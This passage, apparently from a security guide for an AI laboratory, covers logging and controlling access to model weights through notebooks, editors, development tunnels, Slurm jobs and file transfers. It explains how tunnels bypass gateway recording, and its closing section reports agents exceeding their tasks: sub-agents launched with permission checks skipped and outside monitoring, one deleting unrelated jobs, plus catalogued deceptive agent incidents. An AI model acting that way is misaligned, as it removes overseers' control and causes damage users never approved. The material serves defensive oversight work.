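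The proxy can cover all these routes by counting the bytes it sends to each person's browser. With a limit of 1 GB per person per day, a researcher could view thousands of plots, but one account would need 2,000 days to receive 2 TB. Elgridly reported in 2020 that the team had satisfied its auditors in a similar way, by monitoring network use and raising an alert on large outbound transfers instead of logging code. That would catch a large download but wouldn't explain a copy that stayed inside the cluster.

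### Notebook servers that people start themselves

Anyone who can run a job can start a Jupyter server inside it, without JupyterHub. SDSC found that its users often did this with the default settings, which sent their traffic unencrypted, and that they were careless with the notebook's web address. The center regards a notebook as a "backdoor into the user's account". Someone who obtains the address and password can work as that user.

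SDSC first tried educating users and encouraging them to use encryption certificates or SSH tunnels. Thomas and colleagues concluded that users asked to do something difficult "will do the easy insecure thing they've always done". SDSC therefore built Satellite, a proxy that makes the secure method easy. A script requests a token and a unique web address, then submits a job. When the job starts, it sends Satellite the token and the notebook's port number. Satellite connects the address to that port, encrypts the link to the browser, and removes the connection when the maximum job run time has passed, if not sooner.

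SDSC has used Satellite since fall 2020, and more than 60 people used it in a course that year. The paper doesn't compare how many people started insecure notebooks before and after Satellite was introduced, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Satellite doesn't log code, but a proxy like it would be a good place for the laboratory's message logger.

On its own cluster, the laboratory should block notebook connections to compute nodes unless they come from the proxy. SSH tunnels can carry the same traffic, so the rules for remote editors have to cover tunnels too. The program-start log can reveal Jupyter servers that JupyterHub didn't start, and security staff can then ask their owners to move to the supported service. If a team has a good reason to keep its own server, staff can check it with jupysec. NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Security of Jupyter Environments* describes this tool, which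 tests a Jupyter environment against almost 100 rules. File-open logging still covers a server that a team runs itself.

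## Controlling remote editors and development tunnels

A remote editor, like a notebook, is one program split between two machines. Ruth sees the window on her laptop, while a helper on the login node reads files, runs commands and forwards network ports. An SSH connection passes through the laboratory's gateway, which checks who she is and can count the data transferred. A development tunnel runs through another company's relay and bypasses the gateway.

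### How an editor reaches the cluster

VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, makes two SSH connections to open a remote window, according to Microsoft's *Remote Development Tips and Tricks*. The first starts a helper program called VS Code Server on the login node, or finds one already running. The second forwards a port, which means that SSH carries traffic between a numbered connection point on the laptop and one on the login node. The helper accepts connections only from the login node itself, so nobody can reach it directly over the network.

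When Ruth clicks on a file, the window sends a request over the forwarded port, and the helper opens the file and returns its contents. The helper also opens her terminals and runs most of her extensions, add-on programs that often come from outside developers. According to Microsoft's *Remote Development FAQ*, the helper runs under the account she signed in with, so it and the extensions it runs can open any file she can, but no others.

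JetBrains, the company behind IntelliJ IDEA, moves even more of the editor to the cluster. Its *Remote development overview* describes a complete editor that runs there without a window, and a thin client on the laptop that displays it. The JetBrains Gateway launcher connects over SSH, starts the editor, forwards a port and opens the client. JetBrains plans to replace Gateway with its Toolbox App, although the 2026.2 help pages still describe Gateway. In July 2026 it disabled a new SSH connection method by default while it gathered feedback. Because the connection method is still changing, the laboratory should retest its recording after each major update.

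Some engineers distrust these helpers. *VSCode's SSH Agent Is Bananas*, a post on the cloud company Fly.io's blog, contrasts VS Code with Tramp, an older Emacs tool that runs ordinary shell commands on the remote machine. VS Code instead installs its own program there, which can browse the file system, edit files, start terminals and keep itself running. The post describes being "a little nervous" about allowing this on development servers and far more worried about it on production machines. The helper has no more permission than Ruth, so the stronger objection is that it does so much outside her recorded terminal.

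Microsoft warns that a compromised remote machine could also use the connection to run code on the user's laptop. An intruder with root access on a login node could therefore try to reach the laptops of everyone editing there.

### What recorders capture of an editor session

A terminal recorder copies the text that passes through a pseudo-terminal, but VS Code connects without requesting one. A log in the Okta support forum question *connecting to okta pamsft managed server via ssh from vscode* includes SSH's message that it will not allocate a pseudo-terminal. Teleport's *Visual Studio Code* explains how to connect the editor with a short-lived certificate, but not what a recording of the session contains. Teleport's standard recordings consist of terminal output, so they probably contain none of the editing.

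| Recorder | What it keeps when someone connects with an editor |
|---|---|
| Teleport's standard recording | Terminal output, so probably no edits |
| Tlog | Text exchanged while the helper starts, and possibly none of the editor's terminals |
| HashiCorp Boundary | The raw data, but no replay of forwarded ports or file transfers |
| AWS Session Manager | The fact of the connection, but not its contents |

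Tlog can record an SSH connection that has no terminal, as Cendio's bug report shows, but it may miss the terminals that Ruth opens inside the editor. Tlog is limited to one recording per session number, and these terminals inherit the session number of the connection that started the helper. Red Hat documents the same problem with terminals on GNOME, a Linux desktop. Allowing only one session per SSH connection solves the problem for ordinary terminals but not for these, because the helper opens them itself. The laboratory needs to remove tlog's limit or rely on other records.

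Boundary keeps all the data, but HashiCorp's *Recorded sessions operations* explains that it does not create replays of forwarded ports. An investigator would need special software to interpret VS Code's messages and would learn even less from a JetBrains session. JetBrains' *FAQ about remote development* states that the client and the editor encrypt the traffic between them even inside an SSH tunnel, so a gateway that decrypts SSH still stores unreadable data.

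AWS's Session Manager, an access tool for machines rented from Amazon, can't log the contents of SSH connections because it only carries the encrypted traffic, according to AWS's *Enabling and disabling session logging*. A laboratory that rents its cluster from Amazon shouldn't assume that this tool records what engineers do in editors that connect over SSH.

Kernel logs fill most of these gaps. The rule for the weights directories logs each file that the helper opens there, with Ruth's login ID. The program-start rule logs the commands she runs in the editor's terminals, and the code repository keeps the changes she commits. The main remaining gap is the text that appeared in those terminals.

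An investigator may still connect an event to the wrong session. If Ruth leaves the helper running on Tuesday and reconnects on Wednesday, Wednesday's commands carry Tuesday's session number. The investigator can correct this using the gateway's log of connection times. A long-running helper also keeps the permissions it started with, so one that started during a grant could still open the weights after 18:00. The laboratory should end everyone's helpers overnight, and Ruth's whenever a grant expires.

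### How a tunnel avoids the gateway

A firewall that blocks only incoming traffic doesn't stop a development tunnel, because the cluster machine makes an outbound connection and no program on it has to wait for incoming ones. Microsoft's *Developing with Remote Tunnels* describes the steps for VS Code. The user starts a tunnel on the remote machine and signs in with a GitHub or Microsoft account. The machine then connects to a relay in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The user signs in to the same account from another computer, and the relay joins the two connections.

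| The laboratory's control | What happens when someone uses a tunnel |
|---|---|
| Hardware key and approved laptop | The relay checks a GitHub or Microsoft account instead |
| Recording at the gateway | The traffic doesn't pass through the gateway, and it has its own end-to-end encryption |
| Access that ends at 18:00 | The tunnel stays open until someone stops the program, which can run as a background service |
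| Limits on data leaving through the gateway | Only the relay's own limits apply, and Microsoft set those to prevent abuse of its service |

If Ruth used a personal GitHub account for the tunnel, anyone who took over that account could reach the login node with her permissions and copy files out over the same connection. Disabling her company account might not close the tunnel.

A tunnel can also give other people access to a single port, such as the one a dashboard uses. Microsoft's *Security* states that tunnels are private by default, but their creator can open them to a GitHub organization, to everyone in the company's Microsoft directory, or to anyone. The creator can also issue access tokens, which work for whoever holds them and currently expire after 24 hours. By default, Microsoft removes the tunnel itself only after 30 days without activity.

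Most people who start tunnels probably just want a convenient editor. Microsoft's *Remote Development Even Better* (2022) announced that anyone could use tunnels without signing up for a preview. Its *Visual Studio Code Server* suggests them for machines with limited SSH support and for people working on a tablet. Someone might also create a tunnel by mistake, because the "Forward a Port" command uses SSH in a window connected over SSH but uses Microsoft's relay in an ordinary local window.

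Intruders have also used these tunnels. In 2024, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that a Chinese espionage group had used VS Code's tunnel feature against government networks in Southeast Asia. Later that year, SentinelOne and Tinexta Cyber described a campaign against large IT service companies in southern Europe, which they had interrupted early. The attackers broke in by other means and then used tunnels to control the machines from outside. Microsoft owns both the software and the relay, so the traffic can look normal on a network where developers use VS Code.

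### Blocking the relay

The most important control is to allow outbound connections from the cluster only to listed destinations. This prevents a tunnel from reaching its relay, no matter who starts it. Teleport recommends restricting outbound traffic even on hosts that use its enhanced recording, since logging a connection doesn't stop data from leaving.

Office networks and laptops usually need wider internet access, so there the laboratory can block Microsoft's tunnel service by name. Two patterns cover the service's own addresses:

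```
*.devtunnels.ms
*.rel.tunnels.api.visualstudio.com
```

Microsoft's list also includes the sign-in pages of GitHub and Microsoft, but blocking those would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Other companies run similar relays under other names, so a list like this can't replace the default block on the cluster.

The block slows researchers down mainly during setup, because editors normally download their helpers and extensions from the internet. VS Code can instead download the helper to the laptop and copy it across over SSH, and JetBrains offers a similar option. The laboratory can keep an internal collection of extensions that its staff have reviewed. Microsoft's *Remote Development using SSH* notes that some extensions download further components after installation, so staff will have to include those or tell people which extensions don't work. Anyone who wants a new extension has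 to wait for a review, and if reviews regularly take more than a day or two, people will look for ways around them.

The firewall should log the node and time of each blocked attempt to reach a relay, so that staff can use the program-start log to find who made it. Security staff should first ask what the person was trying to do, because an honest researcher's attempt to open a tunnel reveals a fault in the supported editors.

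### Editor policies

Microsoft offers three policies that let administrators disable its tunnels completely, forbid anonymous access, or allow only accounts from chosen company directories. Microsoft's *Configure and deploy Group Policy Administrative Templates for Dev Tunnels* specifies that these policies work only on Windows. The policies can prevent mistakes on Windows laptops, but the cluster's Linux machines depend on the firewall.

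JetBrains lets administrators restrict which editors people install on the host and whether they can forward ports. On Linux, however, it stores these settings in a file under the user's home directory. The user can normally edit that file, so the restrictions help keep setups consistent but can't be the only barrier. JetBrains also sells a central management service, but the company's *Remote development support* describes only limited support for remote setups.

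By default, Ruth's VS Code helper listens on a port that any account on the login node can try to connect to. The helper accepts only connections that provide a random key stored in a file only she can read, but with 400 people sharing a few nodes, a second barrier is sensible. A VS Code setting worth distributing to everyone replaces the port with a Unix socket, a local connection point that Linux can restrict to her account. Users will see a few more sign-in prompts, because Microsoft turns off the sharing of SSH connections in this mode.

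Those prompts can become annoying. If Teleport requires a hardware key touch for every SSH session, Ruth may need two touches to open one window. The two connections must also reach the same machine, so each login node needs its own name. A shared name that connects people to the least busy node could put the helper on one node and the second connection on another.

### Limiting port forwarding

Turning off port forwarding would stop VS Code from working over SSH. In *TCP Port Forwarding for VS Code Remote SSH on Hugging Face Space*, a user of an AI hosting service posted a log in which VS Code's helper started normally but the server refused the forwarded connection. On login nodes, where hundreds of people edit code, the laboratory should limit forwarding rather than ban it.

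The limit matters because VS Code requests dynamic forwarding, as the Okta user's log shows. This feature lets programs on the laptop request connections to any address the login node can reach. Ruth could use it to reach a notebook server on a compute node without going through the laboratory's notebook proxy, whose message log and byte count would then omit that traffic.

HashiCorp's *Failed to set up socket for dynamic port forward* advises people who use VS Code through Boundary to permit forwarding to any destination. That should fix the connection error, but the editor needs to reach only its own helper on the same node. In OpenSSH, the most common SSH server, these lines allow that and little else:

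```
AllowTcpForwarding local
AllowStreamLocalForwarding local
PermitOpen 127.0.0.1:* localhost:*
```

The first two lines let the laptop open connections through the node but turn off remote forwarding, in which the node accepts connections and passes them back to the laptop. The third line limits ordinary forwarded ports to destinations on the node itself. A laboratory with a different SSH server needs equivalent settings and should test them with both VS Code and JetBrains.

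These settings control only what the SSH server forwards. *SSH Agent Forwarding with Visual Studio Code Remote*, a reposted forum answer, repeats a warning that users with shell access can install their own forwarding programs. A firewall between the login nodes and the compute nodes' notebook ports restricts all programs, including those users install themselves.

Restricting forwarding will end researchers' direct access to dashboards on compute nodes, such as charts of a training run's progress. Researchers use these dashboards every day, so the laboratory should first make them available through the notebook proxy, which already checks identity and counts bytes.

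Forwarding can be off entirely on the few nodes where people with a grant work on weights interactively. Ruth would then edit her conversion script on a login node and run it from a recorded terminal on the conversion node. She would lose the editor's debugger when she might most want it, but she could do most of her debugging with a small test model on an ordinary node.

Files can also leave through the editor's normal connection, because the helper has to send a file's contents to the laptop for the editor to display them. For working with local tools, Microsoft suggests SSHFS, which makes remote folders appear on the laptop, or the copying program rsync. JetBrains editors can also browse remote files through Teleport using SFTP, SSH's file transfer protocol. The ban on SSH file copying in Ruth's everyday role covers SFTP, and also SSHFS because it uses SFTP. Rsync runs as a separate program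 on the node, where the program-start log records it.

For all of these, the gateway should count the bytes it sends to each person's laptop, which it can do without decrypting them. The notebook proxy's limit of 1 GB a day could apply to both routes together. Editing code uses far less than that, so few researchers would notice the limit.

### A managed environment people will choose

Restrictions work better when the supported editor is at least as convenient as a tunnel. A laboratory can offer this through a managed development environment, which it sets up and maintains with the editor, extensions and connection already working. An engineer opens a web page, signs in with a hardware key and gets the project as she left it.

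A browser-based editor can run like the laboratory's notebooks, as a time-limited scheduler job behind JupyterHub and the proxy. Because the laboratory configures the environment, it can start each terminal under a recorder, install only reviewed extensions and remove the download button. As with notebooks, the settings that Ruth's account could change need a check outside the job, so the proxy should enforce the data limit.

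The laboratory has to choose the software carefully. Microsoft's license doesn't allow anyone to host VS Code Server as a service, so a browser version needs another product, such as the open-source code-server. GitHub Codespaces is a ready-made service, but it normally runs on GitHub's cloud machines instead of the cluster. Vendors can also discontinue commercial products. In November 2025, JetBrains' FAQ still listed the company's own CodeCanvas as a supported provider, although JetBrains had decided to retire it. Neowin's *JetBrains retires CodeCanvas, will be unusuable on March 31, 2026* reported the closing date.

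Maintaining such an environment might take one or two engineers, but a bad one could waste more time than that. If it wasted five minutes of each person's day, 400 people would lose about 33 hours daily, the work of four full-time employees. The laboratory should measure how long the editor takes to open, how often it disconnects, and how many people go back to their desktop editor. The SSH route should stay available because some people will have good reasons to go back, such as an extension that doesn't work in a browser or a slow connection from another country.

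### Which route to allow

| | Editor over the gateway | Managed browser-based environment | Development tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory can record | Connection times and bytes at the gateway; commands and opened files in the kernel logs | The same, plus terminal text and, if the proxy logs them, the editor's messages | Commands, opened files and the outbound connection in the kernel logs, but not what the tunnel carries |
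| What can leave | Any file the person can open, up to the gateway's daily limit | What the page displays, and any downloads the laboratory permits, up to the proxy's daily limit | Any file the person can open, up to the relay's own limits |
| When to allow it | Everyday code editing on login nodes, with forwarding limited to the node itself | The default for most people, and the only editor for work that needs a grant to open weights | Never on the cluster; only on separate machines with no weights, no confidential code and no route to the cluster |

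## Tracing batch jobs and file transfers

Terminals, notebooks and editors need a person to connect, but most of a cluster's work runs when nobody is at a keyboard. A large job needs many GPUs at once, and these are rarely free when someone requests them, so the job Ruth submitted after lunch didn't start until 19:40. Her terminal recording ends at the submission, so the record of what the job did has to come from the scheduler, the compute nodes, the storage system and the network.

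### What Slurm records about a job

Ruth submits her script with Slurm's `sbatch` command. According to Debian's *sbatch*, the command exits as soon as Slurm's controller, the central program that manages the queue, has received the script and given the job a number. `sbatch` can also read a script from another program's output, in which case there may be no script file for an investigator to find.

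If an administrator has set up an accounting database, Slurm keeps a record of every job there. SchedMD's *sacct*, the developer's manual for the command that searches this database, lists more than 100 fields. These are the most useful for tracing a job:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `User`, `UID` | The account that ran the job, by name and number |
| `SubmitLine` | The full command that submitted it |
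| `Submit`, `Start`, `End` | When it entered the queue, started and finished |
| `NodeList` | The compute nodes it ran on |
| `AdminComment` | A note that only administrators or Slurm itself can set |
| `SLUID` | An identifier for one particular run of the job |

A job number can cover several runs. By default, Slurm may put a batch job back in the queue after a node fails, and the new run keeps the old number. `sacct` then shows only the latest run unless the investigator asks for duplicates. If the job copied files before the node failed, the default search would give the wrong times and perhaps the wrong nodes. The SLUID avoids this because it changes with each run. Slurm also reuses job numbers, but only after about 67 million jobs, which would take 18 years at 10,000 jobs a day.

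The database has fields for the amount of data a job read and wrote, but Slurm doesn't collect these figures by default. SchedMD's *slurm.conf* describes add-ons that count traffic over the network and to Lustre, a file system common on large clusters. They count all of this traffic on a node, so the totals are accurate only for a job that doesn't share its nodes. Large training jobs usually don't share nodes, which makes these counts an easy check on the storage system's log.

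Anyone with an account can use `sacct` to list other people's jobs unless an administrator restricts this. Submission commands can reveal what a team is training and how, so the laboratory should let each person see only their own jobs.

### Saving the script and its environment

Slurm normally discards the script once the job is over. This line in its configuration keeps the script, along with the environment variables that were set when the person submitted it:

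```
AccountingStoreFlags=job_script,job_env
```

A job's saved environment variables can help an investigator find the session in which it was submitted. Grunewald (2024), in *Find out submit host of past job?*, asked how to identify the machine that had submitted a finished job, because Slurm seemed to lose this information when the job ended. Another administrator suggested saving the job's environment, which includes the machine's name. An investigator can use that name and the submission time to find the right terminal recording. Engineers can change their own environment variables, so investigators should check them against the recording. The variables also often contain passwords and access tokens, so the database that stores them needs as much protection as the archive of recordings.

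If this laboratory runs 20,000 jobs a day and each script takes 10 KB, it will store 200 MB of scripts a day, or 73 GB a year. That is little data for a cluster but a lot for a database that administrators have to upgrade. In *enabling job script archival*, Edmon (2023) recalled a database that grew so large that the site had to delete the saved scripts and environments before it could upgrade Slurm. Slurm has since started storing identical scripts only once. But in SchedMD's *Ticket 23818*, an administrator reported finding no setting to delete old scripts, and had heard of upgrades that took many hours. The laboratory should time an upgrade on a copy of the database before it has years of scripts to convert. It should also turn on archiving, because by default Slurm doesn't archive old job records when it deletes them.

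A saved script may contain little more than `python copy_weights.py`, so an investigator also needs the version of the code that was approved for the job.

### Checks at submission

Slurm's controller can run a laboratory's own check on every job before accepting it. The check could refuse any job that has no time limit or that would use weights without an approved request. It could then write the request number in `AdminComment`, which Slurm always saves, so that reviewers can trace each job to a reason and an approver.

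The check has to be fast because the controller can do little else while it runs. It should look up the request in a local list that the access tool keeps up to date, without waiting for a reply over the network. The check also can't account for everything a job will do, since a program may determine which files to open only after it starts, so file permissions still have to limit what the job can read.

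SchedMD also documents a setting that logs the account, address and type of every request to the controller. The log includes changes and cancellations as well as submissions, so it can help identify who stopped a colleague's job.

### Logging in to a node where a job is running

When a job isn't working properly, Ruth may connect to its compute node over SSH to investigate. Slurm doesn't automatically treat that connection as part of the job, so commands she starts there could keep running after the job ends.

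SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* describes an add-on that fixes this. When someone connects to a node, the add-on checks whether they have a job there and refuses the connection if they don't. If they do, it moves the connection's processes into the job's cgroup. Slurm then ends those processes when the job ends, and the kernel log can label them with the job. For jobs that can access model weights, the laboratory would still require approval before anyone connects.

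The default settings are meant for testing, so the add-on lets a user in even if it can't attach the connection to a job. This prevents a mistake from locking administrators out. SchedMD recommends setting both `action_adopt_failure` and `action_generic_failure` to `deny` on production clusters. When a user has several jobs on a node, the add-on may not be able to determine which one the connection is for, and by default it picks the newest. Investigators should therefore treat the job label on an SSH session as only probably correct.

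A laboratory that rents its cluster should check whether the add-on is enabled. The AI cloud company CoreWeave doesn't configure it in its Slurm product, according to the company's *pam_slurm_adopt*. Until the customer does, anyone with a registered SSH key can log in to any compute node and work outside Slurm.

### Jobs without a login ID

On a login node, the login ID connects each command in the kernel log to a person. Slurm jobs probably don't carry this ID in most installations, because the program that starts them on a compute node is a background service, which normally has no login ID for them to inherit. Slurm's documentation doesn't say whether jobs carry the ID.

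An administrator may be able to give Slurm jobs a login ID. The manual page *pam_loginuid* lists the programs meant to use the module that sets this ID, such as the SSH server and the cron scheduler. Slurm isn't among them, although there are probably others, according to the page. Slurm's source file *pam_ses.c* (Mecozzi, 2006) can run such modules when a job starts, but only if an administrator turns this feature on, and its purpose is to apply resource limits. A job could get a login ID this way only if the administrator also added the login ID module.

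The laboratory can find out by submitting a job that runs one command:

```
cat /proc/self/loginuid
```

If the job prints 4294967295, it has no login ID. *Why exclude unset auid in STIG rules* (Grubb, 2016) explains that Linux stores a missing ID as −1, which appears as this number. Common audit rules exclude it because it would otherwise match a condition for IDs of 1000 and above. On compute nodes, this exclusion leaves out almost everything people run.

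A second rule covers these jobs by using the ordinary user ID:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -F uid>=1000 -F auid=unset -k job-program-start
```

One rule logs each program that starts without a login ID under a person's account or an account created for a job. The laboratory's rule for opening weights files applies with or without a login ID, so it already covers jobs.

If Ruth has only one job on the node, her user ID and the time are enough to find it in Slurm's accounting record. If she has more than one, the investigator also needs the cgroup. Slurm puts all of a job's processes in a cgroup, as SchedMD's *Control Group in Slurm* explains. eBPF tools can record which cgroup a process belongs to. Before Slurm 26.05, the cgroup's path contained the job number. It now contains the SLUID, although an option restores the old form. If a laboratory upgrades without adjusting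 its log searches, they may no longer match kernel entries to any job.

A wrong login ID is worse than a missing one. If an administrator restarts Slurm's node service by running it directly from an SSH session, the service inherits the administrator's login ID and passes it to every job it starts. Restarting it through the operating system's service manager avoids this. An alert for any job process whose login ID and user ID belong to different people would catch the mistake.

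### The same records in Kubernetes

In Kubernetes, people and programs send their requests to a central program called the API server, which can log each one. An administrator has to choose what it logs and in how much detail.

| What an investigator needs | Slurm | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Who submitted the job | Accounting record | Audit log entry for the request that created the job |
| What it was supposed to run | Saved script and environment | Container image, command and settings, if the audit log includes the contents of requests |
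| Where it ran | `NodeList` | Audit log entry that assigns the pod to a node |
| Checks before it ran | Submission check on the controller | Admission policy on the API server |
| Who opened a shell in it | SSH log and `pam_slurm_adopt` | Audit log entry for an `exec` request |

The audit log may list a program where an investigator expects a person. When Ruth creates a job, Kubernetes creates the pod that runs it, so the log lists a Kubernetes service as the pod's creator. An investigator can trace the pod to Ruth because the pod's description includes its job's identifier, and the log entry for that job lists Ruth. The laboratory should save the contents of requests that create jobs and pods, because Kubernetes may delete the jobs and pods soon after the work finishes, but it shouldn't save the contents of requests that create stored passwords.

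User IDs are less helpful than in Slurm because many containers run under the same ID, often root's, no matter who submitted them. The investigator has to use the pod's name or cgroup to connect a kernel event to a person.

When someone opens a shell in a running container, the audit log contains an entry like this one, shortened here:

```
15:20:04  user=ruth  verb=create  resource=pods/exec  pod=convert-x7k2p  command=bash
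```

Newer versions of the Kubernetes command-line tool produce the verb `get` instead of `create`, so an alert should cover both. The entry includes the first command, `bash`, but not what Ruth typed afterwards. Tetragon or the Security Profiles Operator can log the programs she started in the container. Kubernetes' copy command also uses `exec` to run the archiving program `tar` in the container. The audit log shows that someone ran `tar`, but the amount of data has to come from the network or storage log.

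### Which log covers a file transfer

A session recording can show a transfer command and its progress bar if someone types the command in a recorded terminal. It seldom shows anything useful when the transfer starts on a laptop or in a script. The machine or service that holds the files has a more reliable record.

| Method | What a session recorder captures | Server-side record |
|---|---|---|
| Single command over SSH | The command's output, if the target host has a recorder that covers sessions without a terminal | Program start and file openings in the target's kernel log |
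| scp and sftp | The command and progress, if someone types it in a recorded terminal | SFTP server's log, with file names and bytes |
| rsync over SSH | The same | Program start and file openings in the kernel log; bytes in the storage log |
| rsync's own server | The same | The server's transfer log, once an administrator turns it on |
| Globus | Nothing once the transfer is under way | Globus's record of the transfer and the logs of the servers at each end |
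| Object storage | The command, if someone types it in a recorded terminal | The storage service's log of reads and writes |

Suppose Ruth uses SSH from a login node to run one command on the conversion node. The login node's recording contains what she typed and any reply. Red Hat notes that an administrator has to set up recording for that user on the target host to record such a command where it runs. A laboratory that installs tlog only on login nodes would have no recording of a command that someone sends directly to another machine.

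OpenSSH's file transfer server logs only errors by default. This line in the SSH server's configuration makes it log each file:

```
Subsystem sftp internal-sftp -l INFO
```

When a transfer finishes, the log then gains an entry such as:

```
close "/weights/main/step48000-16bit/part-007.pt" bytes read 5000000000 written 0
```

Since 2022, OpenSSH's scp has used the same protocol as sftp by default, so this log covers both. Older versions of scp start a separate program on the server, which the kernel's program-start rule records.

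The program-start entry for rsync often includes the file paths. If it doesn't, the rule that logs opened weights files records them. A researcher may have a harmless reason to use rsync instead of scp, since rsync can resume an interrupted copy and skip files that haven't changed. Both features can make a transfer much smaller than the directory it copies.

Globus is a transfer service that many research institutions use. A person requests a transfer on a web page, and Globus tells one server to send the data directly to the other. The transfer can run for hours after the person closes the page. If the laboratory uses Globus, it should regularly copy Globus's transfer records to its own log server, because neither a terminal recording nor Slurm's accounting will contain them.

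Object storage keeps files in named containers called buckets, and programs read and write them through web requests. Cloud providers often log the creation of buckets by default but not individual reads and writes. On Amazon's S3, for example, an administrator has to turn on logging for reads and writes. Logging transfers of model weights takes little space. Uploading 2 TB in parts of 100 MB takes 20,000 requests, which would add 20 MB to the log if each entry were 1 KB.

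A storage service can also copy data from one bucket to another internally. The compute node sends only short instructions, and the data never passes through it. The kernel log therefore has no file openings and the network log has no large transfer. Of these three logs, only the storage log shows the copy.

### One copy in five logs

On Wednesday morning, the security team finds a new 2 TB copy of the weights in a bucket called `eval-main` and wants to know how it got there. The weights came from the cluster's shared storage, as 400 files of 5 GB each. The laboratory creates a separate account for each approved job that opens weights, so Ruth's name doesn't appear in most of the logs. These are the relevant entries, shortened and with one file standing for all 400:

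```
Access     16:45:10  request=4471  user=ruth  approver=omar  account=run-4471
                     read=/weights/main/step48000-16bit  write=eval-main
                     reason="Copy for Wednesday's evaluation"
Scheduler  job=88213  sluid=sEKQ7M2RT0C900  user=run-4471  uid=5471  node=node017
                     submit=16:52:03  start=19:40:12  end=20:13:55  admincomment=4471
Kernel     19:40:30  node017  pid=73114  login=unset  uid=5471  cgroup=sEKQ7M2RT0C900
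                     open /weights/main/step48000-16bit/part-001.pt
Storage    19:40:30  node017  uid=5471  read 5.00 GB  /weights/main/step48000-16bit/part-001.pt
Storage    19:40:35  10.20.3.17  identity=run-4471  write 5.00 GB  eval-main/part-001.pt
Network    19:40:30 to 20:13:50  10.20.3.17 -> 10.40.0.8  sent 2.03 TB
```

The team starts with the last storage entry, which gives the account `run-4471` and the address 10.20.3.17. The laboratory's address list maps this address to node017. Slurm's accounting record has one job for that account on that node at 19:40, number 88213. The job's `AdminComment` refers to request 4471, which records Ruth, Omar and the reason.

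The team can then check what the job did by matching the SLUID in the scheduler's record to the cgroup in the kernel log, which shows that process 73114 opened all 400 files. The storage system logged 2 TB of reads from the weights directory and 2 TB of writes to the bucket. The network log shows that node017 sent slightly more than 2 TB, because packets also carry addresses and other overhead. If it had sent 4 TB, the team would have to look for a second copy.

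Matching names and sizes don't prove that the bucket contains the weights. To confirm that it does, the team can compare the checksums of the original files and the copies. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents. The saved script and the approved version of the code show what Ruth set the job to run.

### When a log is missing or a clock is wrong

Each log contains something that the others lack, though they overlap enough to limit the damage if one is missing.

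| Missing log | What the team can't establish from the other four | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who requested the copy, who approved it and why | The ticket, and the terminal recording from when Ruth made the request |
| Scheduler | When the job entered the queue, and its script | The code repository, and the submission entry in the login node's log |
| Kernel | Which process opened the files | The saved script, which shows the programs the job was meant to start |
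| Storage | How much the job read from each file, and what it wrote to the bucket | The bucket's current contents, if nobody has deleted them |
| Network | Whether the node sent a large amount of data elsewhere | Slurm's network traffic count for the job, which gives a total but no destinations |

Separate accounts for jobs make the access log more important. If Slurm had run the copy under Ruth's own account, her user ID would be in every kernel entry. Slurm ran it under `run-4471` instead, and only the access log connects that account to her. The submission check should write her name in `AdminComment` next to the request number, so that two systems record the link.

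Mismatched clocks can make accurate logs misleading. Slurm's log files don't include a time zone by default. If the scheduler's machine used California time and everything else used UTC, its log would show the job starting at 11:40, five hours before Ruth submitted it. Slurm's `rfc5424_ms` log format includes the time zone. Setting every machine to UTC also avoids the problem.

Smaller clock errors are harder to notice. Suppose node017's clock is two minutes fast and someone else's job starts there at 20:14. The kernel log would place about 20 of the 400 file openings after that job started, and an investigator who matched them by time alone could blame the wrong person. The SLUID prevents this mistake for kernel entries. The network log has only addresses and times, so it depends most on accurate clocks, especially on nodes that several jobs share.

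The laboratory should synchronize every machine with the same time servers and have the log server add its own arrival time to each entry. The test event that each node already sends regularly can include the node's current time. If that time differs from the arrival time by more than a few seconds, either a clock is wrong or entries are arriving late, and the problem needs fixing before an investigation depends on the logs.

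## Attributing what AI agents do under an engineer's account

An investigator can use the access, scheduler and kernel logs together to trace a copy of the weights to Ruth's request, but this does not prove that she chose the commands. Engineers now give much of their work to coding agents, which use a language model to read files, write code and run commands to complete a task described in plain language. An agent that Ruth starts normally runs under her account, so the logs record its commands under her name even if she never read them.

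Companies outside AI research have the same problem. DTEX, which sells insider-threat software, says in its *i³ Threat Advisory* that business leaders want to know whether an employee or "an AI agent acting on their behalf" performed a task. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, recommends asking whose identity an agent uses and whether the logs separate its actions from the user's.

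### Two commands under one name

On Thursday, Ruth asks an agent to test ten settings for her conversion script on a small model and to cancel any leftover jobs. She also has 25 unrelated jobs in the queue. The kernel log then gains these two entries, shortened here:

```
15:40:02 UTC  login=ruth  account=ruth  session=655  parent=bash   scancel 90112
15:41:17 UTC  login=ruth  account=ruth  session=655  parent=agent  scancel --user=ruth
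```

Ruth typed a command that cancels one job, and the agent ran one that cancels every job under her account, including 25 that the agent had nothing to do with. Slurm's accounting record names only Ruth's account as having cancelled them.

The entries differ only in which program started each command. Agents often start a shell that then runs the command, so the investigator may have to trace back through several parent processes. Even then, the log does not record what Ruth asked for or whether she approved the command.

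An engineer's intention can differ sharply from what her agent did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by an organization that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive. The catalogue contains only known cases, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are. In any of these cases, anyone relying on a log with only the user's name would have blamed the user for what the agent did. An engineer who misused her access could also blame an agent, so the laboratory needs records that can test both explanations.

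### The deleted jobs at Anthropic

Section 5.2.5 of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how agents deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster after an employee gave an agent an open-ended task. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's AI use, and its automated monitoring didn't cover it either.

The task involved starting more agents. The main agent started these sub-agents with a setting that skips permission checks, because it was following old instructions that nobody had revisited. The sub-agents were also outside the monitoring, and one of them deleted the jobs. The deletion led staff to discover the agents and shut them down.

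Anthropic's explanation that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs is plausible, since a slightly too broad command would be enough, as in Ruth's case. To confirm it, an investigator would need a transcript of the session to compare the sub-agent's instructions, the jobs it had identified as its own and the command it ran. A kernel log could have supplied only the command.

Another incident from the same report left better evidence. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) describes several agents that shared a notebook while doing safety research, where their task was to find training data that looks harmless but makes a model misbehave. One agent wrote in the notebook that it would refine existing methods and stop looking for new ones, and others followed. Researchers noticed only three days later, when someone read the notebook to find out why progress was slow. They could still establish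 what had happened and the reason the first agent had written down.

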